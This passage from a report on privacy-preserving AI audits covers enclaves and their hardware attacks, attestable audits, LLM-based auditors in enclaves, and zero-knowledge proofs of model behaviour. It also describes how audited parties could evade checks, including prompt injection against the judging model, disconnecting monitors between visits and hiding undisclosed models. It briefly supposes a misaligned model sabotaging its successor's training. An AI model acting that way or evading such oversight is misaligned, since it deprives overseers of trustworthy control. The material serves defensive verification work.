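Both parties rely on the chip makers (AMD or Intel, and Nvidia) to protect their certification keys, certify only genuine chips and write sound firmware. If a chip's secret numbers leaked, someone could forge its attestation reports. Every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator can't easily have a special version made to spy on one audit.

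The parties also have to trust whoever checks the attestation. Trask and colleagues point out that anyone can run a checking service, not just Microsoft or Nvidia. A government institute could run its own, and each party can in principle check the reports itself. A small evaluator will probably use the cloud provider's service because it is already there, which is sensible unless the provider also owns the model under audit.

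Recent research suggests that a cloud provider might be able to defeat some enclaves without the chip maker's help. This weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that the two would have to collude to read the data. The Hacker News (2026) and Tom's Hardware describe flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP, disclosed in January and April 2026, that a malicious host could exploit. SecurityWeek reports another weakness, disclosed in October 2025, that affects current Intel and AMD enclaves and Nvidia's attestation but requires physical access to the machine.

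The chip makers' responses depended on the kind of attack. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists updates that fix the flaw disclosed in January, some dated as early as summer 2025. AMD and Intel say their products are not meant to withstand attacks that require physical access. Intel (2025) said the October research did not change this position, and AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to another reported physical attack. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the October weakness outside the laboratory.

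The attestation report includes the firmware version, so an auditor can avoid flaws that newer firmware has fixed by refusing to send data to a machine with an old version. This works only for flaws that somebody has found and reported. No firmware version protects against the physical attacks, so the auditor also has to consider who can enter the room where the machine is kept.

That casts doubt on a claim Trask and colleagues made about the 2024 design, that the enclave could run on either party's internal cloud because nobody needs to trust the host. If the test is worth stealing, a third company with no stake in the result now looks like a much better host. The model's owner would likewise be unwise to put valuable weights on a machine in the evaluator's building.

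An evaluator can also plan for a possible leak. The biology researcher could split 1,000 questions at random, send only half to the enclave and keep the rest offline, then test the owner's next model on both halves. If the owner has trained on leaked questions, the new model should do better on the half that went into the enclave first. With scores around 80%, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the researcher could detect a gain of seven or eight points fairly reliably but would often miss a gain of three.

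## Audits whose execution outsiders can check: Attestable Audits and auditor-in-a-box

In the enclave trials with Anthropic and Google, only the participating organisations could check what the enclave ran. Customers have to take their word for it, and can't tell whether the model they are using is the one the auditor tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that would let customers check both. A 2026 project called auditor-in-a-box instead uses an enclave to run a language model that replaces the human intermediary who would otherwise read both sides' secrets.

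### From an audit to a customer's reply

Before an attestable audit, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions. The audit then runs in three steps, each in its own enclave.

1. Preparation, which is optional. The owner sends its encrypted model to an enclave, which makes a quantized copy and signs the fingerprints of both versions. Outsiders can then accept the smaller model as a copy of the larger one without seeing either.
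2. Audit. The owner sends in the model, and the auditor sends in the test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps both sides' code away from the enclave's own software, and produces one overall result. It publishes the result and a signed statement in a transparency log, a public list of such statements.
3. Use. A new enclave downloads the statements from the log, and the owner loads the model it wants to serve. If the model's fingerprint doesn't match, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise the customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives the reply with another signed statement.

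The statements form a chain:

$$M \to M_q, \qquad (M_q, T) \to R, \qquad (M, p) \to (x, R)$$

Here $M$ is the full model, $M_q$ the quantized copy, $T$ the test, $R$ its result, $p$ a customer's prompt and $x$ the reply. Each arrow is a signed statement that ties inputs to an output. A customer can follow the chain from a reply back to the audit without seeing the weights or the test questions. If the reply is harmful, the customer can show the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

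The fingerprints would reveal even an undeclared 8-bit copy of a model, which tests through public interfaces often missed. The check also works for closed models, because customers don't need a copy of their own for comparison.

In the paper's pseudocode for the audit step, the enclave signs the fingerprints of the model and the test but not the result. This is probably a mistake, since the text describes the result as part of the signed statement. If a developer implemented the pseudocode exactly, someone might be able to attach a different score to a genuine signature.

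Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals.

| Goal | What it requires | How the design provides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model verifiability | The attestation identifies the exact weights and code | Fingerprints in the signed statement |
| Audit verifiability | The result comes from an approved version of the test | Fingerprints of the test code and questions |
| Confidentiality | The weights and questions stay secret | Encryption with keys created inside the enclave |
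| Transparency | Outsiders can inspect the test environment | Published enclave software, build scripts and fingerprints |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one session carries over to another | A fresh enclave with empty memory and no permanent storage |
| Output verifiability | Customers can tell that a reply came from the audited model | A signed statement with each reply |

The threat model includes attackers who can intercept, alter or forge network messages, and attackers who control the machine and can copy its memory or return it to an earlier state. It excludes attempts to block the service. The design also doesn't stop customers from learning about a model's weights by sending it many prompts.

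Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop an attacker with physical access, which now looks optimistic. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a separate proposal with a similar name, cites an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys needed to forge certificates, and therefore recommends a neutral host.

### The prototype's speed, cost and accuracy

The Cambridge team built its prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, so everyone involved has to trust Amazon. Because the enclave had no GPU and little memory, the team ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, quantized to 4 bits, on four CPU cores. It gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: XSum (summarizing news articles), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and ToxicChat (real user messages, including some jailbreaks). For comparison, it ran the same benchmarks without an enclave on CPUs and on an Nvidia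 L40S GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | Graphics processor, 16-bit model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

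The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of a run on a graphics processor, but that figure matches the four-core run without an enclave. The enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor run.

Even so, a small audit is cheap. A typical summary was 38 tokens long, so generating 500 of them in the enclave would take nearly three hours and cost about $1.10, not counting the time to process the articles. Generating them on the graphics processor would take about a minute and a half.

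The cost matters much more in the third step, because the owner has to run every customer's conversation in an enclave, not just one test. At the prototype's speed, a 256-token reply takes over two minutes. A million such replies a day would cost about $15,000, compared with about $300 on graphics processors.

Newer hardware should remove most of this penalty. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead as low as five times with GPUs that support enclaves. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) measured a slowdown of 1.87 times on a protected H100 with unoptimised software, mostly from encrypting traffic between the CPU and GPU. The 2026 pilot with Google reported an overhead of less than 5%.

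The enclave model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit model, a gap that chance would not easily explain with 500 questions. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to lower precision and a difference in how much text the models could take in at once. Part of the gap came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. With those excluded, the enclave model scored 57.4%. The toxicity figures amount to 12 toxic replies against 13, which is almost no evidence about the effect of quantization.

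The preparation step lets an owner audit the quantized model and serve the full one, so any ability lost in quantization affects what the certificate means. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit as a valid approximation, which seems reasonable for an average score but less so for the researcher with secret biology questions. If quantization makes a model slightly worse at rescuing a failed virology experiment, the audit will understate what the full model can do. An auditor looking for dangerous capabilities should insist on testing the version that customers get.

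### What a valid certificate leaves open

Customers see the test's fingerprint but not the questions, so they still rely on the auditor and the regulator to choose a good test. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) report a similar limit in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. With each reply, their enclave signs a statement that a particular open-source safeguard ran. This made replies about 25% to 38% slower to generate, and the check detected every simulated attempt to alter the safeguard, the reply or the signature. But one of the safeguards they tried detected only 54% of unsafe content, and the proof would be equally valid for the 46% it missed. They warn developers not to advertise it as proof of safety.

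Imamura points out that a developer may also run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. A model with a 10% chance of passing a test has about an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Imamura proposes that whoever relies on the certificate specify the test in advance, but this doesn't limit the number of attempts.

A transparency log could help with that, because Schnabl and colleagues' enclave publishes one record when it starts and another when it finishes. If the enclave accepted the model only after the log had received the first record, readers could count the audits that started but never reported a result. They wouldn't know whose audits these were, because the first record doesn't identify the model.

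A fingerprint also covers only what its designers included. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that a pre-launch review of WhatsApp's enclaves found several flaws that undermined users' privacy, all of which Meta fixed. The firm warned that any input the hardware doesn't measure can become a vulnerability. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, gives settings such as feature flags and start-up arguments as examples. If an unmeasured setting can switch off a filter, two services with the same weights and audit score may behave differently.

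Imamura's version would make certificates easier to reuse. An enclave audits the weights once and signs the score together with the weights' fingerprint. Any open-source server that reports the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded can then use that certificate. The same method could certify secret source code if, as Imamura proposes, another enclave compiles the program and links the code to the finished product. The working demonstration only runs a standard security scanner on a Python script in an enclave and signs the report.

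These certificates all come from tests written in advance. For evaluators who need to explore a model's internals, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes an enclave that would give them signals from inside the model without releasing its weights. The paper describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, but nobody has yet built and tested the part that evaluators would use.

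### A language model that reads both sides' data

Many audit questions require judgement, such as whether a conversation is about work or whether a document describes a dangerous experiment. *Auditor-in-a-Box* (Rinberg, 2026) uses an open-weight language model in an enclave to answer such questions.

The parties first write a plan that lists the inputs, each step of the computation and the outputs. A step can be Python code or an instruction to a named model. Both parties sign the plan and send their encrypted data to the enclave. The enclave runs only what they signed, and each party receives the outputs the plan assigns to it.

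In the demonstration's example, a user uploads a batch of her chats, and a fictional AI lab called OpenBrain is allowed to ask what percentage are about work and what percentage are personal. The enclave first checks that the question fits the rules both sides have signed. The language model then sorts the chats, and the plan releases only totals, with no personal details or raw text and a minimum group size of three. The user knows that the lab has learned only the split between work and personal chats.

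With 100 chats, the number about work has at most 101 possible values, so the answer contains less than seven bits of information. The lab could instead ask whether more than half are about work, which takes one bit. Ordinary code can enforce the output format, so at most one bit would then leave the enclave per run, whatever the language model did inside.

This is a strong guarantee about the amount of information but not about its value. Whether a company has adopted a particular training method fits in one bit, and a competitor might pay a lot to know it. Bits also add up over repeated runs. In a similar design, Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, suggests a limit of about 40 questions per session, each with four possible answers (true, false, unsure or error):

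$$40 \times \log_2 4 = 80 \text{ bits}$$

That is too little to extract a 256-bit cryptographic key, but four such sessions could be enough. The owner therefore needs a limit across sessions as well as within each one.

Rowstron's experiments give some idea of how reliable a language model is in this role. The system audited 21 published research codebases as if they were secret, taking 20 to 85 minutes each. It found that 18 of them fully implemented what the accompanying paper described, and the three exceptions looked correct on inspection. When Rowstron paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the system answered "no" all 21 times.

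It was less consistent on three questions of judgement: whether the code seemed complete, whether it was good enough for production, and whether its cryptography was correct. The answers shouldn't depend on the paper, yet 18 of 63 changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. Someone who receives only the final answer can't tell whether it was clear or might change if the audit ran again.

The experiments also didn't test confidentiality. Rowstron emulated the enclave on an ordinary computer and used a remote Gemini model, so in a real audit with this setup, Google would have seen some of the owner's files. A smaller model could run inside the enclave, but Rowstron expected it to perform considerably worse.

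The box could also limit what AI companies learn about their customers. Some customers insist on zero data retention, meaning the AI company deletes their conversations after processing them. The company then can't spot misuse spread across many harmless-looking messages. Rinberg proposes that the company keep the conversations encrypted, with a key that only the enclave holds. According to a companion paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026), the enclave never evaluates questions outside the agreed scope, and any change of scope needs new signatures from both sides. Rinberg acknowledges that this is no longer zero retention, because the conversations still exist and could leak.

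### Agreement, appeals and attempts to mislead the model

Rinberg compares writing a plan to negotiating a contract, in which one side drafts and the other edits. But a vague phrase may cause more trouble in a plan, because the language model interprets it immediately, using records that one side can't see. Companies that disagree about a contract can argue over the facts later. Rinberg wants software that lets both sides edit a plan together and see what results a proposed instruction would give on other data. The demonstration includes an early version.

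Sometimes the model will raise a false alarm. The accused party can then correct the data, for example by fixing a typo that triggered the alarm, or propose another question whose answer would show that the alarm was false. If the model mistook an internal product name for a reference to a public figure, a second question could establish what the name refers to. The enclave evaluates these appeals under rules that both sides have signed, so neither side can use an appeal to extract data from the enclave or widen the audit's scope.

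Rinberg argues that a wrongly accused party will always have evidence to clear itself, so the designers can use a sensitive detector even if it raises many false alarms. This seems too optimistic, partly because the evidence may not be in any record and partly because of the workload. If ten of 10,000 records show real violations and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the accused party has to rebut about 500 false alarms.

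A dishonest party could also keep filing appeals until one succeeded, but a public list of appeals would expose this by showing a long series of rejections. For each successful appeal, the list includes a short description written by a language model, such as a note that someone corrected a misspelled name. These descriptions can reveal much more than one bit, so the output limit needs to cover them too.

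Either side might also put text in its data to steer the model towards the answer it wants. Open weights make this easier, because anyone can practise on an identical copy beforehand. Rinberg suggests having the enclave choose at random among several models, and letting each side add a secret filter to detect such attempts. A commenter on the post proposed using five closed models from different countries and accepting the majority's answer. That would make practice harder, but the parties would have to trust models they couldn't inspect.

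Rowstron relies on deterrence and doesn't expect to prevent such attempts. The owner commits to its files before the audit starts and signs a record of what the model read. If the owner planted misleading text, the evidence stays in its files, where a court could find it. The detailed record normally stays private, so this helps only if someone becomes suspicious enough to look.

Auditor-in-a-box runs its example plans in a real enclave, but Rinberg states that users' data and the execution of plans are "not actually secure". Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and a restart may erase plans and data. Nobody with a reason to break the system has tested it. It demonstrates the procedure but is unsuitable for confidential records.

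### Proving that nothing else is running

An enclave can prove that an agreed check is running, which Rinberg calls a positive commitment. A negative commitment would prove that nothing else is going on. Suppose an enclave checks a company's main training data every week for customers' personal information and always reports finding none. Every report could be correct even if another team elsewhere in the company is training a model on customers' personal information.

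An attestation covers only one enclave, so it doesn't help much here. Gloria Z points out that the operator could start a second enclave on the same machine, with a different model and no monitoring, and neither enclave would have information about the other. An auditor could compare the declared work with a data centre's power use and network traffic, or rerun jobs chosen at random, as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also proposes. But Gloria Z concludes that nobody has a settled design for proving that an owner has declared everything.

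The company also chooses what data to send to the enclave. The reader who proposed the majority vote thought this made tampering too easy and suggested that the enclave query the data centre directly. That would leave the owner less room to edit the records, but someone would still have to make sure the enclave was connected to all the right systems.

Rinberg therefore gives this task to a person with wide access, similar to METR's embedded reviewers at Anthropic. The reviewer studies the company's data and code, decides which questions matter, and turns one of them into an automatic check that might release one bit a week. The reviewer later returns to confirm that the check is still connected to the systems the company uses, and to look for new questions. A program can't do this by itself, because it can only examine systems that someone has connected to it. It may also lack the information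 needed to interpret the data it collects, such as how the company's scheduling software divides chips among projects.

The automatic check keeps the reviewer's work useful between visits, since it can run every week without exposing more of the company's secrets. But its reports are reliable only if the company leaves it connected. If the reviewer comes every six months on a known date, the company could disconnect the check the next day, feed it harmless data and collect about 25 clean reports before reconnecting it. Unannounced visits would make this much riskier for the company.

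Rinberg goes too far in suggesting that a reviewer with full system access can supply a negative commitment. Anthropic's staff presumably have wider access than any outside reviewer, but their first search for cybersecurity incidents missed one of the four they eventually found.

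## Zero-knowledge audits: proving a result without showing data or model

Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust its chip maker and whoever can access the machine. A zero-knowledge audit doesn't require trusting either, because its evidence is a mathematical proof that anyone can check on an ordinary computer. However, producing the proof takes the owner far longer than running the model.

The audit has four steps.

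1. The owner publishes a commitment to the model's weights and another to the data.
2. The auditor names a computation, such as the model's accuracy on a set of test questions.
3. The owner runs the computation on the committed weights and data, and publishes the answer with a proof.
4. Anyone can check the proof against the commitments without seeing the weights or the data.

Suppose the auditor wants to know how accurately an image classifier labels $n$ images. The owner has published a commitment $C$ and claims that the classifier gets a share $a$ of the images right. It proves this statement:

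$$\exists\, W, s:\quad \mathrm{Com}(W,s)=C \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(W,x_i)=y_i\right]=a$$

Here $f$ is the model's architecture, $W$ its weights, and $s$ a secret random number mixed into the commitment. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives image $x_i$ its correct label $y_i$, and 0 otherwise. The formula means that the owner has weights that match the commitment, and that a classifier with those weights scores $a$. Everything except $W$ and $s$ is public. Without $s$, an outsider who suspected that the owner was using a particular open-weight model could compute that model's fingerprint and compare it with the commitment.

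Soundness means that the owner has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement. Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if someone without the secrets could fake a record that looks just like a real one. With the coloured balls, two friends who agreed on the swaps beforehand could film twenty correct answers without knowing either ball's colour, so a film of the real exchange can't reveal the colours. But a film that could have been staged wouldn't convince a stranger. Modern systems therefore derive the random challenges from a hash of the owner's commitments, so that the owner can't pick convenient ones.

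A zero-knowledge audit protects only the owner's secrets. The owner runs the computation, so the researcher with secret biology questions would have to hand them over. If the owner commits to its weights before seeing the questions, it can't retrain that model to suit them, so the score is still informative. But the owner could train its next model on the questions.

### Turning a computation into a proof

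A proof system represents a computation as a grid of whole numbers with rules that connect them. A classifier, for example, picks the label with the highest score. To prove that $c$ is the larger of two scores $a$ and $b$, the system imposes three rules:

$$(c-a)(c-b)=0,\qquad c-a\ge 0,\qquad c-b\ge 0$$

The first condition forces $c$ to equal one of the two scores, and the other two force it to be at least as large as both, so only the larger score satisfies all three.

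The system then encodes the grid as polynomials and tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. If $d$ is a million and the system picks each point at random from $2^{254}$ possibilities, a false claim passes a test with probability at most about $2^{-234}$. The checker needs only a few values, so checking can be very fast even when the computation was long.

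Whole numbers make training difficult, because each training step changes the weights by tiny amounts that rounding can wipe out. Earlier systems rounded down, so that 18 divided by 5 gave 3. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, found a cheap way to round to the nearest whole number. To divide $a$ by $c$, their system requires a result $b$ and a remainder $r$ that satisfy

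$$2a+c=2cb+r,\qquad 0\le r<2c.$$

For 18 divided by 5 this becomes $41=10b+r$, and the only solution is $b=4$, $r=1$. The change raised one small image classifier's accuracy from 59.1% to 70.4%.

### ZkAudit

With ZkAudit, a system built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the owner proves how they trained the model before proving anything about the result. The owner first publishes a commitment to every item in the training set. A public source of randomness sets the training order, because an owner who chose the order could use it to plant hidden behaviour. The owner then proves each training step and commits to the final weights. After that, the owner can answer questions about the data, the weights or both.

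ZkAudit's proof of training provides a kind of completeness that enclave tests and log audits don't. An owner can't hide a copyrighted photograph by leaving it out of the committed dataset, because training on the remaining images would produce different weights. But this guarantee covers only one model, and only the training that the owner proves. If that training started from a public model that somebody else trained, the proof doesn't cover the images that model learned from.

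Both models were small. MobileNet v2, an image classifier, had up to 3.5 million parameters, and the film recommender had about a million. For the full-size classifier, proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, and checking the proof took ten milliseconds. The trained classifiers' accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that achieved by ordinary training.

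| Audit question | System | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where does an item rank among the others, to within 5 percentage points? | Film recommender | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 point | Film recommender | $10.59 |
| Does any training image closely resemble a copyright holder's? | Flower classifier, 1,020 images | $108 |
| How would recommendations change if the training data or settings were different? | Film recommender | $8,456 |

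The first two audits test a complaint that a platform is secretly burying someone's posts. The proof covers a random sample of items, and to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true rank with probability $1-\delta$, the sample needs

$$n=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

items. With 90% confidence, that is 600 items for a margin of 5 points and 14,979 for a margin of 1 point. Five times the precision therefore costs 25 times as much.

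These estimates use 2024 prices for rented machines, and the lowest ones assume that the owner has already proved the training. The last audit requires two proved training runs, so one run of the recommender probably costs about $4,200 and takes about 3,300 hours on one machine. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the $13 million average cost of a financial audit of a large US company. That comparison is too favorable to ZkAudit, because the recommender is tiny and a financial audit includes much work that no proof can replace.

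### Larger models and lower costs since 2024

Most progress since then has been in proving a model's replies, not its training. In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved a reply from a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion per token.

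*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100. Proving a reply takes about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The owner also has to commit to the weights once per model, which takes 39 minutes. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread.

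By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a given text. This suits multiple-choice tests, where the next token is the answer. Proving the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours on one H100. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the audit would cost about $10, including the commitment. An auditor with 24 processor threads could check all the proofs in about 15 minutes.

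*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves whole replies, including the model's random choices and where it stops. FlashProve, by contrast, accepts a truncated reply as valid, so an owner could remove a harmful ending. Sable proved 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so for now the system suits open-weight models.

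| System | Largest model | What it proves | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZkAudit, 2024 | 3.5 million parameters | One training step on one image | 48 to 328 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | One reply | Under 15 minutes | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion (17 billion in use) | Next token after 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | Whole sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |

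These are the developers' own figures, and outsiders have sometimes found older systems slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts published proving times at about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. It also tested a reworked version of zkLLM on a different card, where 32 layers took about 25 minutes. The developers had reported 13 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured another system, DeepProve, at 104 seconds for 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2, or 6.5 seconds per token. Short texts exaggerate the time per token, because going from 4 tokens to 32 raised the total time by a factor of only about 1.8.

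The fast systems also prove results about a whole-number version of the model, which behaves slightly differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original in 13.7% of cases, and FlashProve's choices differed in 7% to 9%. Average test scores are less affected. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a broad exam and a set of maths problems. If an owner serves the original but proves results about the whole-number version, the auditor has to accept those results as an approximation of how the original behaves.

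Training a large language model is still too big a computation to prove in full. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested proof-of-training methods on models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, the operations it covered took 130.6 seconds for a challenge of 512 tokens. At that rate, one machine would need about 8,000 years to process a trillion training tokens. ZkAudit's protection against a doctored dataset is therefore not yet available for the models that copyright holders worry about most.

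### What the checker still has to trust

In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for running zero-knowledge audits as a routine part of software development. They argue that such audits shift trust without removing it, although ZkAudit's developers call theirs "trustless". The checker no longer has to trust the owner's honesty, but does have to trust the cryptography and the link between the commitment and the real system.

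ZkAudit's proofs depend on public parameters generated from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs. More than 75 people helped generate the parameters, which are safe if at least one participant was honest. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could also forge proofs of this type. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept that risk for a bank audit whose evidence matters for five to ten years, and suggest other proof systems for records that have to last longer.

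Software bugs are probably a more immediate risk. FlashProve's developers proved in the Lean language that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, and their faster checker gave the same result on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that someone still has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they describe the system people are running.

It is harder to prove that the audited model is the one in use. Scaramuzza and colleagues give the example of a bank that proves an approved model produced its credit scores, but could still run a different one for its customers. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during emissions tests. A proof with every reply would rule out such a switch, but would multiply the cost of running the service. Enclaves can rule it out for much less if the checker accepts their hardware. Scaramuzza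 and colleagues cite studies in which enclaves caused slowdowns of about 1.05 to 2.13 times.

The commitment also doesn't guarantee that the data accurately reflect their real-world source. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that an auditor of Twitter would need evidence that the input data were valid and that Twitter had converted them correctly for the model. They also say that ZkAudit doesn't protect against poisoned data. If an owner alters a copyrighted photograph enough to evade the similarity test and then trains on it, every proof will still be valid.

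### Checking a random sample of the work

An owner can save most of the cost by committing to every step and letting the auditor check a few. If a share $q$ of the steps is false, the chance that $n$ random checks miss all of them is about

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If 1% of the steps are false, 300 checks miss them all with probability $0.99^{300}\approx 5\%$, and this is about the same for a run of a million steps as for a hundred million. But if only 0.1% of the steps are false, 300 checks miss them 74% of the time, and the auditor needs about 3,000 checks to get back to 5%. Sampling can therefore catch an owner who skips a lot of work, but it is likely to miss a single malicious change.

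The owner has to commit before the auditor chooses the sample. Otherwise it could do only the chosen steps honestly.

Jin and colleagues applied this method to fine-tuning and replies in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. The provider divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. It stores the numbers that pass between blocks and sends fingerprints of those numbers to the customer. Later, the customer picks blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes each one from its stored inputs and compares the results with the stored outputs. Neighbouring blocks share the numbers at their boundary, so a provider who falsifies the run leaves at least one block whose outputs don't follow from its inputs.

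The enclave protects the weights and the customer has to trust its hardware, so this design isn't a zero-knowledge audit. However, the enclave only has to hold one block at a time, so a large model doesn't have to fit into protected memory all at once. Recording the evidence made fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B 18% to 36% slower and took 131 to 201 gigabytes of storage for 2,048 training examples. Checking a block took 21 to 76 seconds.

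An auditor looking for a particular kind of cheating can do much better than random sampling. When 10% of the training examples were poisoned, checking a random fifth of all blocks had a 36% chance of detecting it, while checking a tenth of the blocks that receive the training data had a 98% chance. The auditor had no such shortcut when a provider tampered with a tenth of the parameters in one step. That tampering might affect only one block, and checking half of all blocks would then miss it half the time.

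The enclave must also allow for small numerical differences, because processors round differently. With a common 16-bit format, these differences were sometimes as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter a model's reply, so Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit precision for checking replies.

An owner who doesn't want to use an enclave could prove the sampled steps in zero knowledge. At ZkAudit's slowest setting, 300 single-image steps would take about 27 hours and cost $35. Sampling also makes proving replies cheaper. If each proof costs 72 times as much as the reply, proving one reply in a thousand adds about 7% to the cost of the service. Scaramuzza and colleagues prefer sampling for busy services but recommend full proofs for occasional audits of a single result, especially when the auditor may want to check it again months later.

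### Questions that suit a proof

A zero-knowledge audit can answer any question that the auditor can write as a fixed computation. These questions include how accurate a model is, how often it selects people from different groups, whether a dataset contains a particular file, and some questions about training methods. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, a system that lets an owner prove it trained a decision tree under fairness constraints while keeping the tree and the data secret.

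Other questions can't be computed directly, so the auditor has to accept a substitute. For example, "Did the model learn from my photographs?" could be replaced with "Is the distance between any training image and one of mine below a chosen threshold?" The proof guarantees that the owner did the comparison correctly, but the auditor has to justify the threshold. As in the log audits, the owner can also refuse a question whose answer would reveal too much.

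Open-ended red-teaming suits this design badly. The owner could attach a proof to each reply to rule out a swapped model, but the owner would still see every prompt, and the proofs wouldn't help the tester decide what to try next. Interviews don't fit at all, because an owner can't compute from weights and data whether a manager ignored a warning.

Undisclosed models are also out of reach, because proofs about the models a company has committed to can't show that it has no others.

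## Four assurance levels, their prices, and verification between rival states

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, partly because an auditor who sees only the models a company presents can't find undisclosed ones. Their paper, published in January 2026 alongside AVERI's launch (Fortune, 2026), grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. Its four AI Assurance Levels rise from AAL-1, where the auditor relies heavily on statements by the company's staff, to AAL-4, where the auditor assumes that the company will cheat wherever it can.

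### Judging a company by one of its parts

An auditor makes what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error by examining one part of a company and treating it as representative of the whole. The simplest case is testing only the company's best-known model. The audit can then mislead readers about the company even if every finding is correct.

An audit can also go out of date and no longer describe the product people use. Developers often change a product without changing the model's weights, for example by loosening a filter, giving the model a new tool or sending some users' requests to a different model.

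Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out when agent software feeds it one small task at a time. Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk, because good controls can keep the risk from a very capable model low. Likewise, if a company guards its public interface well but its research network badly, thieves can copy the weights from the network and run them without the product's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading developers have already lost AI research secrets to theft.

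Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do harm inside the company developing it before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Apollo has been working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the point about timing is hard to dispute, since testing a finished model cannot prevent harm that an earlier version has already done.

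Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to avoid abstraction errors by combining evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. The evidence about decisions helps the auditor judge the other evidence. For example, a reassuring safety report deserves less weight if its author would have got into trouble for delaying the launch.

### The four levels

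| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gray-box access; samples of logs and training data; compute records; safety documents; interviews across departments | White-box access to all models; training data; any system, decision or relevant employee | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice visits to sites |
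| Methods | Private test sets, limited red-teaming, a few interviews | Repeating some of the company's own tests; checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Automated monitoring; compute accounting; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Hardware attestation; destroying sample chips to look for tampering; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers |
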